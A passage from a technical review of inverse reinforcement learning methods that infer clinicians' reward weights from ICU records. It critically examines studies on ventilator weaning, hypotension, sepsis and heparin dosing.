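A researcher who assumed the wrong α would get the wrong weight, and could detect the mistake only by looking beyond the first patient to the others, especially the one with failing kidneys. Varied patients are therefore more useful than many similar ones, provided that the doctor is equally reliable with all of them. Multiplying every weight by 10 and dividing α by 10 leaves all the probabilities unchanged, which is one reason to make the weights sum to 1.

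### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the exponential rule to whole trajectories. They begin with Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the model's average totals should match the expert's. Many probability distributions over trajectories do this, so they choose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. Any other choice would favour some trajectories for reasons that the data do not supply. When each action has a certain result, the probability of a trajectory ζ is

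$$P(\zeta \mid w) = \frac{e^{\,w\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(w)}$$

where f_ζ holds the trajectory's total on each component and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is no separate α, because the overall size of the weights does its job.

Fitting starts from a guess at the weights. A backward pass from the end of the trajectories works out how likely each action is in each state, and a forward pass works out how often the model visits each state. The program then compares totals and changes the weights in proportion to

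$$\text{expert's average totals} - \text{model's average totals}.$$

If the expert collects more of a component than the model does, that component's weight goes up. The fit is complete when the expert's and the model's totals match for every component.

For the doctor who gave the higher dose to 73% of patients, a fit that starts from zero weights ends with weights of 3 on adequate pressure and −1 on avoiding kidney injury. These weights reproduce the 73% exactly but again give avoiding kidney injury the wrong sign. Adding enough of the doctor's decisions about the other two patients moves the fit to 5 and 5, which are equal weights with an α of 10.

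Ziebart and colleagues first applied the method to the routes of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, which they recorded by GPS over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. On test trips excluded from the fitting, the fitted model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 77.3% for a model that applied the noisy-choice rule at each junction and 72.4% for one that chose the fastest route.

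Ziebart and colleagues also object to applying the rule one action at a time. Suppose three courses of treatment are equally good, but one begins with stopping a sedative now and the other two begin with waiting. The action-by-action model gives the first course a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, only because those two share a first action. The trajectory model gives each course a probability of one third.

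The trajectory model can produce the wrong rewards when results are uncertain, as they nearly always are in medicine. Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. It weights each action by the average of the exponentiated rewards that might follow. Suppose that one treatment brings a reward of 2 for certain and another brings 4 or 0 with equal chance. The two are equally good on average, but the approximation predicts that the expert will choose the gamble 79% of the time. If a doctor chose each treatment half of the time, the fitted model would underestimate how rewarding the gamble is to that doctor. A later variant, maximum causal entropy IRL, avoids this by averaging over the possible outcomes before exponentiating.

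### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the action-by-action rule but aim for a probability distribution over rewards, on the grounds that behaviour rarely contains enough information to settle on one. They start with a *prior*, which states how plausible each reward is before anyone looks at the data. Each recorded decision then raises or lowers that plausibility according to the noisy-choice model:

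$$P(R \mid \text{decisions}) \;\propto\; P(R)\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

In the noisy-choice formula, Q is the value of taking the action now and acting perfectly afterwards. Ramachandran and Amir assume the expert is trying to maximise the total reward and follows a policy that doesn't change with time or experience.

If every w between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at first and α is known to be 10, the 95% range for w is about 0.14 to 0.86 after a doctor gives the higher dose to 7 of 10 patients, and roughly 0.39 to 0.61 after 73 of 100. That second range would be misleadingly narrow if the true α were 5, because the best-fitting weight would then be 0.75.

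With more components, nobody can calculate the distribution directly, so the program explores it by a random walk. It starts at some reward and works out the best policy. Then it picks a neighbouring reward at random, checks whether the same policy is still best and updates it if not. The program moves to the new reward if it explains the decisions better, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the new reward's plausibility divided by the old one's. In the long run the walk visits each reward in proportion to its plausibility.

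The average of the rewards visited is the single estimate with the smallest expected squared error. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that the best policy for this average reward has the smallest expected loss when the true reward is uncertain. They prefer the average to the single most plausible reward because the distribution often has several peaks.

### Seven weights for ventilation and sedation

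Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, applied Bayesian IRL to deciding when to take a patient off a ventilator, one of the trade-offs that clinicians find hardest to quantify. Waiting too long risks infection and excessive sedation, but a patient taken off too early may need the breathing tube put back (reintubation), which is distressing and can lengthen the stay.

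The reward came from *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation* by Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017), who had set the weights themselves. Their policy matched clinicians on about 85% of ventilation decisions and 58% of sedation decisions. But because its recommendations were sensitive to the weights, Prasad and colleagues suggested IRL as a remedy.

From the ventilated adults in MIMIC-III, Yu and colleagues kept those who spent at least 24 hours on the ventilator, left hospital alive and received the sedative propofol. This left 707 admissions, 566 for training and 141 for testing, divided into ten-minute steps. Thirteen measurements described the patient's state, and the action combined ventilator on or off with one of four propofol levels. The reward had seven weights, restricted to values between 0 and 1 and adding up to 1:

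| Weight | What it multiplies | Sign in the printed formula | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Heart rate, breathing rate and blood acidity within range | + | 0.26 |
| C2 | Sudden changes in those measurements | − | 0.06 |
| C3 | Coming off the ventilator | + | 0.18 |
| C4 | Staying off it | + | 0.12 |
| C5 | Each oxygen-related criterion not met while off it | − | 0.08 |
| C6 | Staying on it | + | 0.28 |
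| C7 | Going back on it | − | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues first tried Abbeel and Ng's procedure, but the policy never converged. They attributed this to the reward components, whose totals depend heavily on how long a patient stays and how often the tube is inserted and removed. A component worth 1 at every step adds up to 144 over one day and 1,440 over ten days, before discounting. Matching totals therefore largely means matching lengths of stay. These depend on the patient's circumstances and even on how short of beds the unit is, so the totals could not separate good care from poor care.

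They therefore turned to the Bayesian random walk. Each candidate set of weights needs its own Q-values, which the program estimated by fitted Q-iteration. This method starts with Q equal to the immediate reward, then repeatedly trains a regression model, here a collection of small decision trees, to predict the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, using only recorded steps. The values changed little after about 40 rounds. The program could then compare the recorded decisions with those values, accept or reject the candidate weights, and try a neighbouring set.

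Yu and colleagues used the test patients to compare the resulting policy with policies trained on equal weights and on three random sets of weights. The table also lists the weights for staying off and staying on the ventilator.

| Weights | Staying off (C4) | Staying on (C6) | Matched both decisions | Matched ventilation | Matched sedation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.12 | 0.28 | 53.9% | 99.7% | 54.2% |
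| Equal | 0.14 | 0.14 | 53.5% | 99.6% | 53.9% |
| Random 1 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 23.5% | 45.7% | 51.0% |
| Random 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 14.1% | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| Random 3 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 17.2% | 34.9% | 54.1% |

Yu and colleagues concluded that doctors prioritize keeping vital signs in range (C1) and avoiding extra hours on the ventilator (C6) over the other five factors.

### Whether doctors really have these priorities

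The agreement figures give little support to that conclusion. The learned weights beat equal weights by 0.4 percentage points, or about 600 of the 150,100 test steps. That is 43 minutes per patient in stays that averaged over a week, and a difference in one patient's stay could account for all of it. Yet the learned C6 is 14 times the learned C7, and equal weights treat them as the same. Riachi and colleagues infer that a large range of weights may lead to similar policies, perhaps because the components are correlated: a failed attempt to take a patient off the ventilator upsets the vital signs and also adds hours on the machine. (The general theory of why different weights can fit equally well comes later.)

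The 99.7% match on ventilation is also less impressive than it sounds, because patients rarely go on or off a ventilator. If each test patient went on once and came off once, a rule that always repeated the last action would be right about 99.8% of the time. Riachi and colleagues recommend measuring how many of the actual changes in treatment a policy predicts, and how many of the changes it predicts are right. Sedation is a harder test, but none of the seven components measures sedation directly. The third random set of weights matched sedation decisions almost as well as the learned set did.

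The paper describes C6 as a cost, but the printed formula adds it to the reward, and because no weight can be negative, the search could not turn it into a cost. Prasad, Cheng and colleagues had already printed the same plus sign for a component they described as a penalty, though they did not restrict the constants to positive values. The learned weights imply that doctors were keen to get patients off the ventilator if the plus sign is only a misprint, but that they preferred to keep patients on it if the program actually used that sign.

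The results fit the printed plus sign better. All three random sets gave more reward for staying off the ventilator than for staying on, and their policies disagreed with the doctors on more than half of the ventilation decisions. The two sets that matched the doctors well gave at least as much reward for staying on as for staying off. If C6 were a cost, the learned weights would favour taking a ventilated patient off more strongly than any other set in the table, so it would be surprising if they matched the doctors best. This evidence is indirect, because policies also depend on long-run consequences, but it makes the conclusion about C6 doubtful and possibly backwards.

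The components have different units, so comparing the sizes of their weights is a mistake under either sign. Bringing all three vital signs from well outside their ranges to well inside changes the reward by up to 3 × 0.26 = 0.78 per step, while ten minutes on the ventilator changes it by 0.28. A reintubation lowers the reward by 0.02 once. If C6 is a penalty, a reintubation is penalized no more than less than one minute of ventilation. The reward counts the extra hours that follow a reintubation separately, but few doctors would accept such a small penalty for the event itself.

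The search may have favoured C1 and C6 for reasons unrelated to doctors. In the noisy-choice model, the denominator changes with the weights, but Yu and colleagues' printed formula for the plausibility of a reward replaces it with a constant, as Ramachandran and Amir's does. Under this formula, a set of weights scores well just by making the recorded care worth a lot, even if the alternatives would be worth just as much. Because the weights must sum to 1, this favours components that add reward at nearly every step and counts against penalties. For a patient on a ventilator, C1 and C6 (as printed) add reward at nearly every step, and they received the largest weights. The three penalties received the smallest, which would happen by chance one time in 35. However, Yu and colleagues elsewhere describe their likelihood as the chosen action's share of the total over all actions, so the program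 may have calculated it correctly.

The paper's other finding, that clinicians attend more to heart rate and breathing rate than to oxygen criteria, comes from a ranking of the measurements that most influenced the learned policy, not from the reward weights. Age ranked first, although doctors don't try to change a patient's age. The ranking was also much the same for the policy trained on equal weights, so it can't be something learned about doctors' goals through IRL.

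Yu and colleagues excluded patients who died, following Prasad, Cheng and colleagues, who argued that most deaths in intensive care have causes that a better weaning policy would not change. That may be true, but no analysis of the remaining records can show how much risk of death a doctor would accept to end ventilation earlier. Riachi and colleagues add that keeping only good outcomes tends to leave the milder cases. But if all outcomes are kept, the method treats care that went badly as an example to follow.

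Even among the survivors, the policy matched sedation decisions least often for the patients whose care had gone best. Agreement was 44.5% for patients who were intubated once and passed their breathing trials, whose records Yu and colleagues call expert data, and 63.4% for patients who were intubated more than once. Yu and colleagues suggest that experts' rewards are harder to infer. Another possible explanation is that reintubated patients had long periods of unchanged sedation, which are easy to predict.

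The results rule out some weights, which is a much weaker finding than a ranking of seven priorities. A reward that gives noticeably more for staying off the ventilator than for staying on it leads to behaviour unlike that of these doctors, whatever their goals were.

### Later attempts to fix these weaknesses

One response is to report a range of acceptable weights. In *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019) call a set of weights admissible if the best policy under those weights scores roughly the same as the doctors' own care, and if the records contain enough similar care to estimate that policy's results with confidence. They applied this definition to 6,883 ventilated patients from MIMIC-III, with penalties for ventilation beyond 48 hours, for reintubation and for abnormal vital signs while off the ventilator.

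The admissible weights clustered around a large penalty for abnormal vital signs off the ventilator, which favours keeping patients on it. Prasad and colleagues say this may show a bias in the doctors' behaviour, since clinicians tend to be cautious about weaning. If C6 in the earlier study was a reward, the two results are consistent. The method can also correct a designer's first guess. Starting from a reward that penalised only long ventilation, it changed the weights from 1, 0 and 0 to 0.82, 0.13 and 0.05. The effective sample size, a measure of how much of the recorded care resembles the new policy, rose from 2.0 to 13.3, which is still very little evidence for judging a treatment policy. This study too included only patients who left hospital successfully.

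Riachi and colleagues propose a related safeguard for the Bayesian search, rejecting any candidate weights whose policy recommends treatments that clinicians rarely or never gave in the same state. The program has little basis for estimating the value of such treatments, and an overestimate could distort the weights.

Other work makes it easier to see how uncertain the weights are. Yu and colleagues published a single set of weights, although the main advantage of a Bayesian method is that it can show a whole distribution. Exploring that distribution is slow when every candidate reward requires a new round of reinforcement learning. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) speeds it up by moving through possible Q-values and calculating the reward from each, which takes much less computation than going from rewards to Q-values. It also handles continuous states,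 such as blood pressure. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) develops methods for putting valid margins of error on quantities that depend on an inferred reward. A margin of error on C6's weight would have shown whether 0.28 really differed from one-seventh.

Researchers have also learned from care that went badly. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) contrasts expert trajectories with failed ones and gives the most influence to decisions where the two groups chose differently. This suits ventilation, where the decision at nearly every ten-minute step is to carry on as before, which reveals little about the doctor's aims. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) learns from comparisons between trajectories, without assuming that recorded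 care is a good example. *Inferring Relative Consequences of Mechanical Ventilation from Observational Data Using Game-Based Comparisons* (2025) relies even less on clinicians' choices. It groups the kinds of breath that occur on a ventilator and infers how their effects on the lungs compare, which could supply part of a reward without asking what doctors prefer.

None of these changes helps if the doctor knew something that the records leave out. Prasad, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a patient whose muscles are too weak to protect the airway, which intensive-care charts may not show. A doctor has a good reason to keep such a patient on the ventilator, but if the charts omit the weakness, IRL shifts the weights toward a general preference for more ventilation. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem.

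## Inferring weights when only past records are available

Each round of Abbeel and Ng's search requires calculating how much of each reward component the latest policy would accumulate. Researchers can measure this in a driving simulator by running the policy, but hospital records cover only the treatments that doctors chose. If a doctor gave the higher vasopressor dose, nobody knows how the lower dose would have affected that patient's blood pressure and kidneys.

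One workaround is to average the results of recorded patients whose care happened to follow the new policy throughout, but hardly any long stays do. If a policy has a 70% chance of agreeing with the doctors on each decision, independently of the others, the chance that it agrees on all 35 decisions in a stay of about three days, with one decision every two hours, is 0.7³⁵, or about one in 264,000. MIMIC-III, which holds data on some 40,000 patients, would probably contain no such stay.

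Comparing treated patients with untreated ones is also risky, because sicker patients get more aggressive treatment, as in the sepsis study by Raghu and colleagues. Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, warn that a program that doesn't account for this may estimate that the drugs do harm, and then search for weights under which doctors would want that harm.

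Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, estimate a policy's totals one step at a time. The expected total of each component obeys the same kind of equation as a Q-value,

$$\mu(s,a) = f(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mu(s',\pi(s'))\right]$$

so a neural network can learn it from single recorded steps, without needing whole stays that match. The estimated totals then go into Abbeel and Ng's search. The weak point is any treatment that doctors rarely gave in a particular state, because the network has to guess its consequences and each guess feeds into the next. Lee and colleagues therefore first train a policy to imitate the doctors and start the search from there. On sepsis treatment, Lee and colleagues report better results than earlier methods achieved. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-If" Explanations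 for Sequential Decision-Making*, object that the estimates are heavily biased unless the starting policy is already close to the doctors' own. They add that the reward components come from the inner layers of a neural network and have no clinical meaning, so the weights on them explain nothing.

### A reward table for low blood pressure

In *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020) wanted a reward that doctors could read and criticise. They avoided estimating totals by using adversarial IRL, which trains a policy and a classifier against each other. The classifier learns to distinguish the doctors' recorded steps from the policy's. Steps that look like the doctors' earn more reward, the policy trains on that reward, and the cycle repeats until the classifier can no longer tell the two apart.

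The policy has to be run on simulated patients. For a given state and treatment, the program finds the most similar recorded moments when doctors gave that treatment, picks one, and uses the state that followed. This keeps the simulation close to real patients, but where doctors seldom gave the treatment, the nearest match may be a rather different patient or one on a different dose.

In interviews, intensive-care doctors told Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez that they think of a measurement as acceptable or concerning rather than as a point on a scale. The reward therefore uses low, medium and high categories for five measurements: mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, lactate and creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail). The program learns the boundaries between categories and a reward for each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A penalty during training pushed most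 of these rewards towards zero, leaving about 73 that mattered.

A table like this can describe a doctor who worries about the kidneys only once blood pressure is adequate, which a weighted sum of the same measurements can't. But it has no single weight for blood pressure, so a reader has to find the trade-offs by comparing combinations. It also grows quickly as measurements are added. Sorting each of the study's 18 changing measurements into three ranges would give about 387 million combinations.

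The study used MIMIC-III records of 16,502 adults, divided into half-hour steps, with five dose levels each for vasopressors and fluids. The policy trained on the table chose the doctors' exact combination of doses 64% of the time, compared with 71% for a policy trained on an unrestricted neural reward. A policy that imitated the doctors without a reward did so 74% of the time. Most mismatches were at high doses.

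Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez then showed the table to a practising intensive-care doctor. He agreed that higher blood pressure and urine output should earn more reward, and the boundary for low urine output matched the level at which he would act. The boundary for low blood pressure, around 47 mmHg, was lower than he expected, but he thought it could still make sense as a state to avoid, since a doctor might act at 55 to keep the patient from reaching 47. He was also interested to see sensible trends for heart rate and lactate, which these treatments don't directly target.

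His doubts were about the middling rewards. In places the table penalised bad creatinine more than bad blood pressure, although he thought vasopressors and fluids could do little about creatinine. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suggest that such oddities arise because the reward reproduces the doctors' decisions only approximately. A simpler explanation is that if neither treatment changes creatinine, its reward is the same whichever one the doctor picks. The decisions then don't show how much doctors care about creatinine, and the program can give it almost any value and still match the decisions equally well.

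The review gives the table limited support because it involved only one doctor, who saw the rewards before judging them. The Plymouth GPs could say which way most facts influenced them and still misjudge how strongly. Similarly, a reviewer can catch a reward that points in the wrong direction, but agreeing that low blood pressure is bad doesn't confirm the size of any trade-off. Under any sensible weights, a patient with nearly everything wrong is worse off than one with nearly everything right. The trade-offs matter when one measurement is good and another is bad. The doctor doubted the rewards for these mixed combinations, and their order changed when Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez ran the program again.

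### Weighing the predicted outcomes of each treatment

Bica and colleagues attach the weights to the outcomes that a doctor could expect from each treatment. Their reward is

$$R(h,a) = w \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[Y_{t+1}[a] \mid h\right]$$

where h is the patient's whole history of measurements and treatments, and Y[a] is what the next measurements would be if the doctor gave treatment a. This is close to the break-even calculation for the vasopressor doses, which also began with what each dose would do. The method is called counterfactual IRL because most of the predicted outcomes belong to treatments that the patient never received. The program first trains a model on the records to predict the next measurements under each treatment, correcting for the fact that doctors chose treatments in the light of the patient's history. It then runs a version of Abbeel and Ng's search, using the predictions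 to estimate each policy's totals, and keeps the weights whose policy came closest to the doctors' totals.

Because the model can predict a next step for any treatment, the search doesn't have to start near the doctors' own policy. But any error in the predictions affects the weights.

Nobody knows real doctors' weights, so Bica and colleagues first tested the method on 10,000 simulated courses of cancer treatment. At each step a simulated doctor decided whether to treat. Treatment shrank the tumour but worsened the side effects, and its influence lasted for five steps. The doctor's true weights were −0.3 on tumour volume and −0.7 on side effects, which describes someone who treats cautiously. Bica and colleagues ran each method ten times:

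| Method | Uses patient history | Recovered weights | Matched the doctor's treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual IRL | Yes | Closest to the true weights | 81.8% |
| Ordinary prediction model | Yes | Right order, but varied much more between runs | 77.8% |
| Ordinary prediction model | No | Failed to recover them | 62.5% |
| Lee and colleagues' method | No | No readable weights | 75.4% |
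| Lee and colleagues' method, extended | Yes | No readable weights | 76.3% |

Treatment history matters here because two patients can have the same tumour volume today even if one has had two recent treatments and the other none. In the simulation, one treatment within the last five steps is just enough to stop the tumour growing, and a second makes it shrink. The doctor has good reason to treat these patients differently, but the decisions seem inconsistent if a method uses only today's measurements.

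The test was favourable because the simulated doctor had exactly the kind of reward that the method assumes, and the data included everything the doctor knew. Even so, the results depended on the doctor's weights. The learned policy scored −2.89 by the cautious doctor's reward, close to the doctor's −2.72. For a doctor who weighted the two components equally, the learned policy scored −3.41, compared with the doctor's −2.81.

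Bica and colleagues then applied the method to 6,631 MIMIC-III patients who had received antibiotics. The policy matched 83.4% of the doctors' decisions, compared with 70.1% for the ordinary model without history. Temperature got the largest weight and white blood cell count the second largest. The researchers consider these weights consistent with guidelines, since fever and a high white cell count are warning signs of sepsis.

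That makes the weights a believable account of what prompts doctors to prescribe antibiotics, but not of the doctors' goals. Doctors want to cure the infection, and would not be satisfied with a drug that brought down the fever and left the bacteria alive. If no component of the reward measures the infection itself, the weight falls on visible signs such as fever. A program free to choose other drugs could then earn reward by prescribing paracetamol. Bica and colleagues describe the method as a way to summarise how doctors behave, without assuming that doctors think in these terms.

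### Curves in place of single weights

A single weight on temperature has another drawback. If 37 °C is better than 39 °C, a linear reward makes 34 °C better still. Chang and colleagues replace each weight with a curve,

$$R = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

where each x is a measurement predicted for the next step. A clinician can look at a plot of each curve separately. Since the curves are simply added up, the method can handle 29 changing measurements where Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's table had five, but it can't express a goal that depends on two measurements together.

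Chang and colleagues also use adversarial training, with a prediction model to supply the outcomes. To stop the doctors' choices from distorting the predictions, they count each recorded step in proportion to

$$\frac{P(a)}{P(a \mid h)}$$

which is how common the treatment is overall divided by how likely it was for that patient. Suppose that doctors give vasopressors at 20% of all steps, but at 80% of steps where the blood pressure is very low. Among those steps, each treated one counts 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times and each untreated one 0.8/0.2 = 4 times. Treated steps then make up 20% of the very-low-pressure group, as they do everywhere else, and the comparison is fairer. The correction becomes fragile when doctors nearly always agree. If they treated 99% of such patients, each untreated step would count 80 times, and a handful of unusual patients would determine the prediction.

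Chang and colleagues set the true reward in a simulation of sepsis with 1,440 possible patient states. When that reward was curved, the best possible policy scored −0.88, the additive method −0.89, the same method with a linear reward −6.45 and counterfactual IRL −7.64. When the true reward was linear, the additive method scored 1.68, the linear version 1.70 and the best policy 1.71. Allowing for curves therefore lowered the score by only 0.02 when they weren't needed. But the test used the simulator itself as the prediction model, so it left out the hardest part of working with real records, which is learning that model from them.

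On 9,404 MIMIC-III stays of patients treated for low blood pressure, the linear and additive versions matched the doctors' decisions equally well, at 74.8% and 74.7%. Their rewards were very different:

| Measurement | Additive reward | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure | Rises above 65 mmHg, falls above 100 | Rises slightly throughout |
| Systolic pressure | Low pressure is bad, but 200 mmHg still earns a high reward | Lower is better |
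| Lactate | Drops sharply above 2 | Higher is better |
| Level of consciousness | More alert is better | Less alert is better |
| Oxygen pressure in the blood | Drops sharply just above 100 mmHg, but is high below 80 | Opposite trend |
| Heart rate | Slower is better, even at 20 beats a minute | Slower is better |

Doctors treating low blood pressure don't aim for higher lactate or a deeper coma. Chang and colleagues think the linear model couldn't represent the nonlinear goals and compensated by reversing the signs of the weights on related measurements. This is good evidence against putting linear weights on raw measurements. It is weaker evidence against linear weights in general, because a designer can build the nonlinearity into the component, as Shi and Knox recommend, for example by rewarding time with blood pressure in range.

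The additive reward also has faults, some of which Chang and colleagues call artefacts. It penalises a mean pressure above 100 but rewards a systolic pressure of 200, although a patient with a systolic pressure that high nearly always has a mean pressure above 100. Both numbers measure the same blood pressure, so the program can divide the reward between them in many ways. Chang and colleagues judged the curves against guideline ranges and a reward that clinicians had designed for an earlier study. That test can expose absurd results, but a correct curve would fail it if doctors' real goals differ from the guidelines.

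These results also show that a match rate is weak evidence about a reward. The linear policy had one of the best match rates even though it gave only fluids and no vasopressors, which doctors use regularly for these patients. Part of the training kept the policy close to the doctors' recorded actions regardless of the reward. When Chang and colleagues removed that part, the additive version's match rate fell from 74.7% to 12.9%, so most of the agreement seems to have come from copying the doctors. Lee and colleagues and Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez also started from imitation, so their match rates need the same caution.

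### Neural networks for sepsis and heparin

Neural networks can represent almost any reward, but they don't provide weights that a clinician could check. Some methods described as deep IRL still use a simple reward. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) uses a neural network to estimate long-run values, but its reward is a weighted sum of six components. These are changes in the SOFA score, a shorter version of that score, mean blood pressure, lactate, blood oxygen and prothrombin time (a measure of how quickly blood clots). The first four come from diagnostic guidelines. A separate step identified the last two as the most important indicators of whether patients died.

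Yu and Huang trained policies on the records of 14,012 MIMIC-III patients, using different combinations of reward components. The best combination left out the two SOFA scores and had an estimated mortality of 11.3%, compared with 12.2% for all six components and 14.5% for the doctors' own care. Nobody treated patients with these policies. The estimates come from a relationship between Q-values and deaths in past records, so they depend on the same data and many of the same assumptions as the policies.

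The paper doesn't report the learned weights, so readers can't check the reward even though its form is readable. This matters particularly for lactate because the printed formula defines that component as a rise in lactate, so the program would reward a worsening patient unless the learned weight was negative.

The policies also gave about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than the doctors. If the weights captured what the doctors were aiming for, the doctors' own treatment should look close to the best available. The doctors may have fallen well short of their own aims, the program may have misjudged what the drugs do, or the inferred weights may differ from the doctors' own. The mortality estimates can't show which of these explanations is right.

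Lim and Lee (2024), in *OMG-RL*, go further and make the reward itself a neural network. They applied it to heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding if the dose is too high. Doctors adjust the dose mainly by a clotting test called aPTT. The program takes in 16 measurements from MIMIC-III records and chooses among six dose levels each hour. Five other networks simulate how patients would respond. Training raises the reward for recorded care and lowers it for the simulated care that the current policy produces. The trained network gives a reward for any combination of patient state and dose, but it provides no reward weights or curves to inspect.

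Since nobody could inspect the reward, Lim and Lee tested its effects. They scored the policy with a second, hand-written reward, worth nearly +1 when aPTT was between 60 and 100 seconds and nearly −1 otherwise. This score rose during training. They also trained a policy on the aPTT target alone, and it did about as well under the neural reward as their first policy did. They concluded that aPTT strongly influences how doctors dose heparin. That is plausible, but the tests don't show whether the neural reward captured anything beyond the aPTT target. The 16 measurements included other clotting tests but not aPTT, so the network had to infer the doctors' aims without the measurement they mainly use.

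More records didn't always help. The policy's total reward rose from 11.7 with 100 patients to 19.5 with 500, then fell to 12.7 with 1,500. Lim and Lee suspect that the quality of care varied and that some of the added records were poor examples. They report only one result for each number of patients, so the fall could also be due to chance. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* lends their explanation some support, because adding poorer trajectories in that study made policies worse unless the method ranked the trajectories by quality.

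The same dissertation lets the reward weights change over time, which Bica and colleagues had named as a next step. A doctor might plausibly want first to stabilise a patient and later to reduce the drugs. The method divides each patient's stay into periods and fits a policy to each kind of period, allowing a different reward in each. It beat methods with a fixed reward on all three clinical datasets. This doesn't prove that the doctors' aims changed, because a reward that can change can also better compensate for other errors in the model, such as a missing measurement or a linear reward when the true goal is nonlinear.

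### What has to be in the records

Counterfactual IRL and the additive method both depend on three standard assumptions about cause and effect:

- **Consistency:** the outcome on record is the one that the recorded treatment would produce.
- **Overlap:** in every situation, each treatment had some chance of being given.
- **No hidden confounders:** the records include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

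Researchers can partly check overlap by looking for treatments that doctors never gave to certain patients. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* also lists sufficient coverage of expert decisions as one requirement of IRL. But researchers cannot confirm from the records alone that nothing important is missing.

Overlap and the absence of hidden confounders are also hard to assume together. Overlap requires doctors to treat some patients with identical records differently. If the records are complete, the differences in treatment must come from chance, habit or error, which is roughly what the noisy-choice model assumes. Doctors would more often attribute them to differences between the patients that the records don't show.

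In an invented example, half of a group of patients with low blood pressure have fluid on the lungs, which the doctor can hear through a stethoscope but which nobody records. Giving intravenous fluids raises every patient's chance of adequate blood pressure by 0.30 but is dangerous for those with wet lungs. The doctor gives fluids to all the patients with dry lungs and to none of the others. In the records, the patients look alike, half of them received fluids, and none of those came to harm. A method that uses only the records will estimate that fluids bring a benefit of 0.30 and do no harm. Under the noisy-choice model, a 50% treatment rate means that the two options were equally valuable to the doctor or that the doctor was choosing at random. Fitting the model therefore leads to the conclusion that this doctor puts no weight on blood pressure or has no consistent aims, although every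 decision was correct.

A more flexible reward wouldn't help, because the doctor made both decisions on the same recorded measurements. More patients wouldn't help either, because the doctor would still treat half of them. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through a one-step decision in which an unrecorded factor makes IRL fail even though the reward is linear.

Recent work tries to account for information missing from the records. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* estimates how much information would have to be missing for the doctors' decisions to make sense. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates factors that the expert could see but the records lack, such as wet lungs in the example, from disturbances that the expert couldn't see either. It relies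 on these disturbances often being unrelated when they occur far apart in time. But it is designed to copy the expert's decisions, so it doesn't produce reward weights.

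## Inferring the weight between two outcomes of a single treatment choice

The problem is simpler when each patient needs only one decision between two treatments, and only two outcomes matter. There is a single weight to find, and nobody has to work out the long-run value of a policy. Luckett, Laber and Kosorok (2017), in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, developed a statistical method for this case. A composite outcome is a single score made by weighting and adding several patient outcomes, here

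$$\omega Y + (1-\omega) Z$$

where Y and Z are scored so that higher is better and ω lies between 0 and 1. Luckett and colleagues assume that clinicians try to give each patient the treatment with the higher expected score but sometimes get it wrong. They regard ω as the patient's own preference, which the clinician's choice reveals at second hand. (Whose values should count is a separate question, which comes up later.)

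### Searching for the weight

The method has four steps.

1. Use regression to predict each outcome under each treatment from the patient's characteristics, x. Call the predictions Q_Y(x, a) and Q_Z(x, a).
2. Pick a value of ω and find the treatment with the larger ωQ_Y + (1 − ω)Q_Z for each patient.
3. Compare these recommendations with the treatments that clinicians gave, and calculate how likely the records are under this ω.
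4. Repeat for a grid of values from 0 to 1, and keep the ω with the highest likelihood.

In the simplest version, clinicians choose the better treatment with the same probability, ρ, for every patient. If the recommendations match m(ω) of the n recorded decisions, the likelihood is

$$L(\omega,\rho) = \rho^{\,m(\omega)}\,(1-\rho)^{\,n-m(\omega)}$$

A second version lets ρ depend on the patient, with ρ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−β·x)). Logistic regression then estimates β separately for each ω on the grid.

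The method needs a grid because the likelihood changes in jumps. A patient's recommended treatment changes only when ω crosses that patient's break-even weight. The three imaginary vasopressor patients had break-even weights of 0.06, 0.25 and 0.60, so every weight between 0.25 and 0.60 produces the same recommendations for them and fits their records equally well. Only patients with break-even weights inside that range could narrow the range.

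In a third version, ω also varies by patient, as ω(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ·x)). A grid over every combination of coefficients would be too large to search, so the program takes a random walk through values of θ, fits β at each step and keeps the best pair it finds.

Unlike the noisy-choice model, this one does not account for how much worse the other treatment is. The first step also requires the three assumptions behind counterfactual IRL, including that there are no hidden confounders.

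### Results on simulated patients

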